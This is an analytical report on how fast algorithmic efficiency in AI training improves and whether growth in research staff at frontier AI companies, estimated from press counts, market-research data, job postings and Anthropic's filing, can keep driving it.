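# Growth in frontier AI research labour as a driver of algorithmic progress, and how long it can last

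## What research labour contributes to algorithmic progress

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They can improve their next model in two broad ways. They can use more training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to fit a model to its data, or they can get more capability from the same compute through a better network design, training procedure or data. More compute requires chips and money. Until recently, better methods came almost entirely from scientists and engineers who thought of a change, tested it and kept it if it worked.

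*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in total staff at frontier AI companies of around two to three times a year over 2023–2025. Total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, so the figure is only a rough sign of how research has grown. No company can keep up such growth for long. One with 5,000 employees that tripled every year would have 405,000 four years later. If new researchers have been driving the improvement in methods, that improvement should slow when hiring does, unless more computing power or AI systems make up for the missing people. How much it would slow depends on how much the researchers were adding, which nobody can work out without a figure for the pace of improvement.

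### Efficiency, progress and growth rates

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Algorithmic progress is growth in that efficiency, stated as a factor per year. At 3x a year, if a model takes 90 units of compute to train now, an equally capable model will take 30 units a year later and 10 units the year after that.

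OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

A developer can also use the gain to train a more capable model. Someone who still has 90 units of compute to spend after two years of progress at 3x a year can train a model that would have needed 810 units with the old methods. Researchers call those 810 units effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by the compute actually used. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5x a year. Combined with algorithmic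 progress at 3x a year, that means effective compute grows about 15x a year.

Factors like these multiply, which makes them awkward to compare, but their natural logarithms add, so most of the literature uses log growth rates. A factor of 3 a year is a rate of ln 3, about 1.10, and a factor of 5 a year is a rate of ln 5, about 1.61. They sum to 2.71, which is ln 15, a combined factor of 15 a year. Dividing ln 2 (0.69) by a rate gives the halving time. At a rate of 1.10, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months.

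Comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort requires dividing the logarithms of the growth factors, but people mistakenly divide the factors themselves. Suppose efficiency grew 9x a year while research effort grew 3x. The correct ratio is ln 9 divided by ln 3, which is 2, because efficiency tripled twice for each tripling of effort. Dividing the factors would give 3. Using logarithms also makes some disagreements smaller. An estimate of 60x a year is twenty times an estimate of 3x, but the corresponding logarithmic growth rates are 4.09 and 1.10, which differ by less than a factor of four.

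### Estimates of the pace

The usual reference point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published or newly measured scores on standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside the network) and the size of its training dataset D:

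L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor on the loss, and A, B, α and β are constants to fit. Ho and colleagues then let the effective values of N and D grow with publication year, so that a 2022 model could perform as if it were larger and had seen more text than an otherwise identical 2015 model. They estimate both growth rates from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the sum of the two rates is the growth rate of effective compute.

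Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year, which later writers round to 3x, with an interval of about 1.8x to 5.3x. Earlier progress in image recognition was slower. Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7x a year.

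The 3x figure, though, only covers progress up to 2023. It also excludes post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including teaching it to reason at length before it answers. Much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

A February 2026 review from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to cover the whole process. Its author, Anson Ho, also led the 2024 paper. His best guess is about 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He presents this as a judgement that might change from day to day. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year.

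The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It scores models from 2023 to 2025 on a composite of benchmarks (standard tests of ability). For each level of capability, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median slope across levels is 16x a year, and a mean weighted by the author's judgement is 60x. The author forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

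"Catch-up" in that title refers to how little compute a developer needs to reach a level that others have already reached. Unlike the leader, a follower can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not let anyone reach higher ones with the leader's compute. The 16x to 60x range is therefore a fair measure of how fast a capability spreads, but a poor measure of what researchers at the frontier add each year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3x to 60x because it is concerned with that spread.

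### Why the numbers disagree

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, but they still differ considerably when they measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale, contains three estimates of roughly the same quantity. Epoch AI lists them as 6x a year from the main statistical model, 20x from a simpler regression and 10x from direct comparison of AI models.

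Data for estimating algorithmic progress are scarce. An estimate needs each model's training compute, its release date and its score on a test that stays informative for years, and companies often keep the compute secret. With few data points, noise can badly distort a fitted line. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that compute needs fall fivefold a month, or about 240-million-fold a year. Nobody believes that figure, but less extreme versions of the same noise affect the estimates people do quote.

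Statistical models avoid the worst of this problem by making more assumptions. Ho assumed in one of his own papers that every company has equally good methods at any given date. This is plainly false, and Parker Whitfill, an economist and critic of the method, argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower because of it. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating in the Epoch AI review. The review also recalculates the interval for the 2024 pretraining estimate using updated data, giving 1.5x to 64x. The central figure barely changed, but the interval is too wide to rule out much.

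In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed known innovations from small models and measured how much efficiency was lost, rather than fitting a trend to finished models. By extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1x a year. The 2024 trend implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. Most of the gain they accounted for came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run.

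| Estimate | What it covers | Factor a year | Log growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pretraining innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 0.74 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.10 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | Mostly pretraining | 6x | 1.79 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 2.30 |
| MIRI | Catch-up, 2023–2025, with post-training | 16x–60x | 2.77–4.09 |

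The estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves several-fold a year still holds up reasonably well, because different methods and simple comparisons give similar results. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, used about the same training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies progress of 2x to 5x a year. The choice of a more exact figure depends on its purpose. To relate progress to the growth of research staff, the two growth rates should come from the same years and the same part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues use a growth rate of ln 3 (3x a year) alongside growth in research inputs from before AI coding agents took up much compute, which is defensible for the past. Using 10x for the present instead would roughly double the growth rate, and with it the progress credited to each unit of growth in research.

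### How much of it is better data

Ho finds it hard to reconcile efficiency gains of 10x a year with how similar the models seem. Almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so at that rate the newer one should be about a million times as efficient. Both are Transformers, the network design that has dominated the field since 2017, and the differences between them do not seem large enough to explain a gain of that size.

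Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gain came from better training data. Researchers normally define algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that extra compute doesn't explain. Millidge objects that the term is misleading. Early models learned from raw web pages, while recent ones learn from text that companies have filtered heavily, commissioned from experts or generated with other models.

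Distillation can produce especially large gains of this kind. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its parent model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. Part of that saving appears only because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Filtering web text seems to help less. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most historical web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, although the makers of the best one claim a tenfold gain. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, so data may not explain all the progress that architecture doesn't.

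*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay whose author claims no experience of training language models, breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Nanochat, a recent project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 of computing, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving combines 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from tuning the software to the machines and 8x from data. Excluding hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or 1.9x a year, and data accounts for a little under half of that in log terms. The author also thinks Amodei's 4x figure involves double counting. When engineers restore efficiency that was lost by moving to a bigger cluster of chips, a company may count the gain as algorithmic progress, although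 outsiders have already counted the chips as extra compute.

In an experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han separated the effects of changes in model design and data. They moved from GPT-2's design to that of the much newer OLMo-2, and from a 2019 collection of pages linked on Reddit to a carefully filtered modern dataset. They warn against the naive reading of their results, that data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Millidge allows that new architectures, optimisers and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) have lately begun to contribute more.

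Better data counts as algorithmic progress under the definition above, since it reduces the compute needed for a given capability, but some of the labour behind it comes from outside the frontier companies. Their own researchers design filters and generate synthetic text, while experts who are not on their payrolls write many of the expensive examples. Epoch AI puts data-related spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars. An analyst who compares all algorithmic progress with the growth of in-house research staff will therefore credit the staff with some work that the company bought elsewhere.

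### What goes into the research

People choose what to try, build it and judge the result. They test their ideas with experimental compute, the computing power used for research runs rather than for the final training of a released model or for serving customers. AI systems now do some of the research work too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

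Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend running AI systems for research. Estimates of human headcount do exist, but they include employees who are not researchers.

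## Counting the employees of frontier AI companies

Most frontier AI companies have been private firms or divisions of larger ones, which the law seldom requires to publish a headcount. Estimates of their total staff growth therefore rely on scattered figures that others collected for other purposes, and these figures can vary widely by source. In late 2025, OpenAI had about 4,000 employees according to the press and about 7,400 according to market-research firms.

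### Where the numbers come from

Companies sometimes disclose how many people they employ. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 tax return of OpenAI's non-profit lists 52 people employed during that year. More often, an executive mentions a number in public or to a journalist. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, argues that such statements are unlikely to be false, because the company could be sued for fraud. But the statements can be very imprecise, and companies choose when to make them.

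Journalists also get counts from insiders and leaked documents. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, news organisations reported that more than 700 of the company's 770 employees had threatened to leave with him. Around the same time The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 at the start of the year to 300. Press counts often lack a clear date, and Epoch AI warns that a number published today may be months old. If a company's staff grows by a factor of 2.7 each year, a count that is three months out of date is about 22% too low.

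Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI companies that relies on company statements and established media outlets. It aims to count full-time, permanent staff and exclude people such as part-time data contractors. Each record includes the date of the count, the date it was published and a confidence grade. The database has few staff counts, with 40 in September 2025 and 51 in Epoch AI's copy from autumn 2026, while its revenue reports rose from 30 to 74. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives 23 November 2026 as the date of the database's last update, but the headcounts in it may be older. To estimate revenue per employee, Epoch AI had to assume that staff numbers had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months.

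Market-research firms such as RocketReach, PitchBook and LeadIQ fill gaps in the headcount data by estimating the staff of many businesses and selling the results. They don't always publish their methods, but Heninger says these can include scraping LinkedIn, surveying companies and reading the news. Their big advantage is regularity, because a firm that scans profiles every month can produce a monthly count.

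Counts based on online profiles can differ from a company's payroll, though. Former employees may not update their pages, and contractors may list the company they do work for as their employer. The data firm must also decide which profiles belong to which legal entity. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 people for June 2026 and classifies the organisation under financial services, while its *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) lists 2,659 employees in total but 5,012 in New York alone.

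### From scattered counts to a growth rate

If a company's staff multiplies by the same factor every year, the logarithm of its headcount rises in a straight line. The usual way to estimate growth is to fit such a line through whatever counts exist:

ln N = a + g × t

With only two employee counts, the log growth rate g is the natural logarithm of their ratio divided by the years between them. OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to about 4,500 in March 2026, a twelvefold rise in 3.1 years. The natural logarithm of 12 is 2.48, so g is 0.80 and the growth factor is e^0.80, or about 2.2x a year.

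Because the method uses ratios, a source that always overcounts by the same proportion still gives the right growth rate. The growth rate is distorted when that proportion changes over time, or when an analyst joins counts from a source that runs high to counts from one that runs low.

Imprecise dates cause a similar problem. Some of Heninger's sources give only the year of an estimate, and he dates those to 1 July. Where a source gives only the month, he uses the first day. He reports that different choices can change a growth rate by 0.4x a year, and that the effect is strongest when half the data are annual estimates. Moving every point by six months shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but moving only half of them can change the slope.

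The effect can be even larger when there are few data points. Suppose one source gives Anthropic's headcount as 300 "in 2023" and another gives it as 940 at the end of 2024. An analyst who dates the first count to 1 July 2023 will get growth of 2.1x a year, while one who knows that it comes from the end of 2023 will get 3.1x.

### The published growth rates

Heninger drew most of his data from market-research firms, often through blogs that had republished their estimates. In September 2025 he put OpenAI at about 7,400 employees, growing 2.0x a year, and Anthropic at about 2,300, growing 2.4x. Google DeepMind had about 6,700 and was growing 1.4x. He thought the data for Meta AI, xAI and DeepSeek were too sparse to estimate a trend, but the latest count for each was smaller than for any of the other three.

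After Epoch AI released its database, Heninger repeated the calculation with its press-based counts. OpenAI's estimated headcount growth fell from 2.0x to 1.7x a year, and Anthropic's rose from 2.4x to 3x. The dating of the counts could alone explain the change for OpenAI, but the change for Anthropic is larger.

Whitfill and Wu assembled another series for *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which studies how researchers and computing power combine. The series covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Heninger took half of his DeepMind data points from it, so it isn't an independent check on his figure for that company. His estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic fall within the range Cunningham and colleagues cite, growth of two to three times a year, but his estimate for DeepMind is well below it.

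The estimates disagree partly because they cover different years. The press and company counts imply that OpenAI grew about 1.4x a year from the end of 2016 to February 2023, and then about 2.2x a year until March 2026. The average over the whole period is 1.6x a year, close to the 1.7x that Heninger derived from Epoch AI's data. That average is fair for the company's history, but the rate since 2023 is better for comparison with recent algorithmic progress, because the average understates how fast OpenAI was hiring when that progress was fastest.

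### The twofold disagreement about OpenAI

Heninger's two kinds of source, press reports and market-research firms, agreed about OpenAI's headcount until the end of 2023. After that, the press counts were about half the market-research figures, and he couldn't explain the gap. Market-research firms have a reason to be accurate because they sell their numbers, and journalists have a reason not to print numbers they can't verify. Heninger noted that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had cautioned against the higher figures.

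Later reports support the lower headcounts for OpenAI. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi last updated in November 2025, gives "more than 3,000 employees", a lower bound that does little to narrow the range. The next month, *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal article also published in the Hindustan Times, gave a figure of roughly 4,000. The article was about financial data that OpenAI had shown investors over the summer, so the headcount may also have been some months old. Revelio Labs gives 7,450 for the last quarter of 2025, nearly twice as many.

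Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, relays a Financial Times report from March 2026. Two people with direct knowledge said that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, with hires in sales and product development as well as research. Revelio Labs's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is 8,532 employees. If that were right, OpenAI would already have passed its year-end target.

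The older numbers are even harder to defend. Revelio Labs counts 3,124 people at OpenAI in the last quarter of 2023, about four times the 770 in press reports about the revolt against the board. The size of the whole staff was part of that story. No plausible lag in reporting could explain the difference.

Revelio Labs' regional figures may explain some of the surplus. The firm places 427 people in South Asia, with a median salary of $13,000, and 102 in sub-Saharan Africa, with a median of $21,000. By contrast, the Journal put OpenAI's average stock award, on top of salary, at about $1.5 million per employee. Many of the people in those regions are probably contractors, or name OpenAI on a profile without being on its permanent staff. This is a guess, since Revelio doesn't explain how it classifies individual profiles.

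These errors distort estimates of growth as well as size. Revelio Labs' count was about four times the press count at the end of 2023 and about twice it two years later. Because the overcount shrank, its series shows growth of only 1.5x a year between those dates, while the press counts imply 2.2x. Heninger's market-research sources for the same company matched the press counts until the end of 2023 and then rose above them, which pushes his growth rate up.

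The best of these figures for OpenAI is about 4,500 employees in March 2026. Reaching the planned 8,000 would require growth of about 2.1x a year from March to December, close to the pace since 2023, but a hiring plan is only evidence of what the company intended. The 4,000 and 4,500 figures do not give a reliable growth rate because both are heavily rounded and the date of the first is uncertain.

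### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's registration statement is a much better source for its headcount than a leak. A company must file this statement before it sells shares to the public in the United States, and it contains a prospectus, a legal document that describes the company's business and finances. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the filing of 26 October 2026 gives a workforce of about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026.

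That is growth of 2.7x a year over 21 months. The filing also reports growth of about 170% in the latest twelve months, which is again 2.7x and implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. The annualised rate for the first nine months of 2025 is therefore also 2.7x. Growth was faster before that, at 3.5x in 2023 according to press counts and about 3.1x in 2024, when headcount rose from 300 to 940. The average since the start of 2023 is 3.0x a year. Anthropic's percentage growth was therefore slower after 2024 than in the two years before, but it did not slow further up to September 2026.

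Revenue offers a check on the headcount. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, cites the filing for revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous twelve months, and gives total revenue for that period as $35 billion. Dividing the total by the revenue per employee gives about 5,300 people. However, the check would be circular if the $35 billion were calculated by multiplying the headcount by the revenue per employee.

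A second calculation gives the same total. A Barron's article carried by Mint puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, up 1,206%. If that increase is measured against the same months of 2025, revenue in those months was about $2.5 billion. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter, gives $4.6 billion for all of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion for the last quarter. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35.1 billion, and dividing that by the $6.6 million of revenue per employee again gives about 5,300 employees. This shows that the published figures are consistent, but not whether Anthropic counted the right people, because the company used its own headcount to calculate revenue per employee.

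The prospectus also provides a check on the older estimates. Heninger's estimate of 2,300 Anthropic employees in September 2025 was about 17% above the 1,960 that the filing implies. His sources were also too high for OpenAI, by a much larger margin. His growth rate of 2.4x for Anthropic was too low, but the 3x that he got from Epoch AI's press counts matches the average since 2023. This supports using press counts where no filing exists, though the evidence comes from only one company.

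### Google DeepMind and the combined total

Google DeepMind's employees are harder to count because it is a division of a much larger company. Epoch AI points out that many of OpenAI's employees work in support roles, and that Google may not include people who do the same jobs in its AI division. For example, a lawyer who handles Google DeepMind's contracts may appear only in Google's total. A count of the division may also omit people who work on AI elsewhere in Google. Google formed the division by merging DeepMind with another research group, Google Brain, so a series that follows DeepMind through the merger can jump without anyone being hired. Heninger's count of 6,700 is more than a year old and mixes press reports with Whitfill and Wu's series, so it is less reliable than the figures for the other two companies.

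| Company | Date | Count | Kind of source | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of 2023 | 300 | Press, from The Information | 3.5x during 2023 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | about 2,300 | Mostly market research, from Heninger | 2.4x |
| Anthropic | 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 | Company filing, from IBTimes UK | 2.7x since the end of 2024 |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | about 7,400 | Mostly market research, from Heninger | 2.0x |
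| OpenAI | December 2025 | roughly 4,000 | Press, from Hindustan Times | 2.2x since November 2023 |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | about 4,500 | Press, from Tetley | 2.2x since February 2023 |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 10,021 | Market research, from Revelio Labs | 1.8x over the latest year |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | about 6,700 | Press and an academic series, from Heninger | 1.4x |

The growth rate also depends on which companies are counted. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew from about 1,070 employees in late 2023 to about 7,600 in March 2026, using press counts for OpenAI and the growth rate from the prospectus to fill the gap for Anthropic. That is 2.3x a year, inside the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If Google DeepMind grew steadily at Heninger's 1.4x a year, adding it takes the total from about 4,750 to about 15,600, or 1.7x a year. Its slower growth has a large effect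 on the combined rate because it already had many employees in 2023. The "two to three times a year" figure therefore describes staff growth at OpenAI and Anthropic well, but probably overstates it for the three companies combined.

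## Separating capabilities researchers from product, sales and other staff

A company's total headcount grows at the same rate as its research staff only if researchers remain a constant share of employees. A laboratory with no customers needs scientists, engineers and a few administrative staff. Once it has a product, it also needs people to sell it, help customers install it, answer complaints and negotiate contracts. Its total headcount can then grow much faster than its research staff.

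Anthropic went through this change in about three years. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $41 million for 2023 and $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), the company went from fewer than 1,000 business customers to more than 300,000 in two years. To meet the demand, it planned to triple its international workforce in 2025 and expand its applied AI team fivefold. Total staff were growing 2.7x a year at the time, so if Anthropic carried out the plan, the rest of the company must have grown more slowly.

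### Who counts as a capabilities researcher

The research share is the fraction of a company's staff who are capabilities researchers, meaning scientists and engineers whose work is to make models more capable or cheaper to train. Most employees fall into one of six groups:

| Group | Typical work | Capabilities researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Designing and testing new training methods, network designs and datasets | Yes |
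| Research engineering and infrastructure | Writing experiment code, keeping training runs going on large clusters | Yes, if the work supports training or experiments |
| Safety | Studying and preventing harmful behaviour by models | No |
| Product | Building the apps and services that customers use | No |
| Sales | Finding customers and helping them adopt the product | No |
| Operations | Finance, law, recruitment, office management | No |

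Company departments match these groups only roughly. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes a chief technology officer who oversees the full engineering organisation and a chief science officer who helps oversee the development of the underlying models. The engineering organisation could include both an engineer who keeps a training run going, who would count as a capabilities researcher, and one who builds the billing system, who would not.

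Inference engineers are harder to classify because their work can also reduce training compute, which is the only compute that algorithmic efficiency concerns. They make trained models faster or cheaper to run, which mostly benefits customers. But in reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a huge number of trial answers, and the compute for those answers is part of training. An engineer who halves the compute needed per answer therefore also reduces the compute needed for this stage of training. Ideally, an analyst would count each inference engineer by the fraction of time spent on such work, but outsiders seldom know that fraction.

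Companies also differ in what work they do in-house. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) counted 27 openings at xAI for work on human data, such as labelling training examples, but found no dedicated labelling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Other laboratories tend to outsource this work or advertise it less openly, so xAI's research share could look lower just because it employs its labellers directly. OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips. Chip designers are not capabilities researchers, because a better chip makes compute cheaper without reducing how much of it a model needs.

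The case for counting safety researchers is stronger, because their methods often make models more useful. Training with human feedback can make a model less likely to do harm and better at following instructions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, may find faults that a capabilities team can fix. Still, leaving safety staff out is better if the aim is to measure how much labour companies direct at capability. If they were counted, moving people from capabilities to safety would not change a company's measured research effort.

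How safety staff are classified probably has little effect on the totals. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Olson (2026) gave a rough estimate that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries perhaps 400 people, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 7,600 employees the month the column was published. Even if everyone on the plane worked for those two companies, safety staff would be about 5% of their combined employees.

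### How a falling research share slows researcher growth

The number of researchers R is the total staff N multiplied by the research share s. The growth factors therefore multiply as well:

growth in R = growth in N × change in s

The growth rate of researchers equals the growth rate of total staff plus the growth rate of researchers' share of staff, with all three measured as log changes. When that share falls, the number of researchers grows more slowly than total staff.

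A hypothetical company starts with 100 employees, 60 of them researchers. If its total staff grow 2.3x a year for three years while the research share falls to 30%, it would end with about 1,217 employees, 365 of them researchers. Total staff would have grown 12-fold, but researchers only 6-fold, or 1.8x a year. Researchers would make up about 27% of the added staff.

The growth rate depends on the proportional change in the share, not on its level, so a fall from 40% to 20% would give the same 1.8x. An analyst without a reliable figure for the share therefore only needs to judge roughly how far it has fallen, for example by half or by a third.

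It also limits how much the definition of a researcher matters. If safety staff were a steady 5% of the hypothetical company and an analyst counted them as researchers, the researcher share would fall from 65% to 35%, and the number of researchers would grow 1.87x a year instead of 1.83x. A broader definition changes the growth rate substantially only if the added group is large and grows at a very different pace from the rest. Infrastructure engineers could meet both conditions, but safety staff probably don't.

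### What job postings show

Job postings are the most detailed public evidence of the kinds of people companies want to hire. Denain and Hutcheson categorised the roles open in early March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its share of openings had risen over the previous year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

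Many of the new sales-related jobs are technical. Roles helping customers use AI rose from 5% to 11% of Anthropic's openings and from 11% to 17% of OpenAI's. They have titles such as "Forward Deployed Engineer" and "AI Success Engineer", so counting every engineer as a researcher would miss much of the shift towards sales.

The 12% and 7% are shares of openings, not of current staff. They can still give a rough idea of how fast the number of researchers is growing. If nobody changes jobs within the company, then over one year:

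growth in R = 1 + (G − 1) × h / s

G is the growth factor for total staff, h is the share of researchers among the people added, and s is the research share at the start of the year. If s was 40% at both companies, which is only a guess, and hiring matched the postings, the number of researchers at Anthropic would grow 1.5x in a year with total growth of 2.7x. The number at OpenAI would grow 1.2x with total growth of 2.2x.

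Those results are probably too low. Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single "Research Engineer" listing might lead to one hire, ten or none. Companies also recruit well-known researchers directly, or buy a start-up to get its staff, and neither route needs a public advertisement. Sales teams are more likely to need a separate listing for each city and industry. Sorting openings by department may also place some capabilities researchers under engineering or infrastructure.

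Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* illustrates how much the results can depend on how roles are sorted. Lindsay had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, classify openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sales made up about 40% of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, well above the figures from Denain and Hutcheson. Lindsay's sales category includes marketing and partnerships. The research category includes alignment and interpretability, which are usually safety work, but leaves out engineers who work on compute and scaling. The first choice overstates the research share as defined above and the second understates it, so the errors partly offset each other.

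Differences in how the two analyses sorted openings can't fully explain their different results, because they also cover different dates. Lindsay found chip and hardware roles only at DeepMind, whereas Denain and Hutcheson found 21 chip-related openings at OpenAI. Those 21 were 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 openings in total and about 50 in research. Lindsay found only seven research openings at OpenAI, across ten named research teams.

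Lindsay considers three explanations for that low number: the teams were full, OpenAI was hiring researchers privately, or it had finished its main research and was turning to products. Lindsay favours the last. Private hiring seems at least as likely, because by March OpenAI was advertising for researchers to develop new reinforcement learning methods, and its plan for 8,000 employees included more research staff.

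Job postings tracked over time would be better than snapshots, because a job that takes six months to fill is six times as likely to appear in a snapshot as one that takes a month. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. An analyst can use it to count new listings each month and see how long each stays up. Even a perfect archive would miss research hires that the companies made without advertising.

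### Employee profiles, contributor lists and company filings

Online profiles describe people who already have jobs, so they avoid the main weakness of job postings. An analyst can sort the profiles by job title and divide the number of researchers by the total. But AI companies use vague titles such as "Member of Technical Staff", which can mean a scientist who designs training methods or an engineer who maintains the website. Contractors who name an AI company as their employer also make its research share look too low, because they are counted in the total but not as researchers.

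The errors can also change from year to year, which distorts growth estimates. A researcher who becomes a manager or stops updating a profile can disappear from the research count. Companies that fear losing staff to rivals may encourage researchers to reveal less about their work.

Contributor lists in technical reports on new models have the advantage that the company itself decides who took part. But they can include people who tested the model, arranged its release or checked legal questions, so counting every name can overstate the number of researchers. They can also leave out researchers whose experiments failed or who were working on a later model. If one report credits only a core team and the next credits everyone who helped, the list will grow even if the staff does not. These lists are most useful when a company keeps the same rules for whom to credit and says what each person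 did.

A company filing could show how many capabilities researchers one firm employs, but the 5,300 employees that thezvi cites from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) are the whole staff. The filing is also preliminary, and the company may still change it. Mint adds that revenue per employee more than quadrupled in a year, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. None of these figures shows how many of the employees are researchers. Revenue per employee can rise whether a company hires scientists or salespeople, and code per engineer measures output, much of which now comes from AI.

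The filing's spending figures look more promising because they separate research and development from sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that research and development spending rose about 5x between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while sales and marketing spending rose 16x. These figures do not establish that sales staff grew three times as much as research staff.

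But most of the research spending is for compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, up from at least $1.20 billion a year earlier, which is also a rise of about 5x. Sales and marketing spending includes the fees Anthropic pays to partners and cloud companies that resell its models, and those fees rise with sales. Revenue rose 14x over the same period, so the fees alone could explain much of the 16x rise.

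Share-based pay makes spending an even less reliable guide to staff numbers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that Anthropic had not yet recorded any expense for its restricted stock units, which are shares promised to employees if they stay and the company goes public. If the company had listed on 30 June 2026, it would have recorded $2.9 billion for them at once. The accounts therefore omit a large part of what employees earn, and a large expense will appear in the quarter of the listing even if Anthropic hires no one. The share-based pay that Anthropic did record rose almost eightfold between the two half-years, from $286 million to $2.2 billion, far faster than its headcount.

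### Whether research staff have outpaced total staff

A contributor to the AI Futures Model, a quantitative forecast of AI progress, estimated that OpenAI's total staff had grown 2.3x a year since January 2023. The contributor thought this was probably an upper limit on the growth of research staff, which might have been slower because OpenAI was also hiring in product, sales and marketing.

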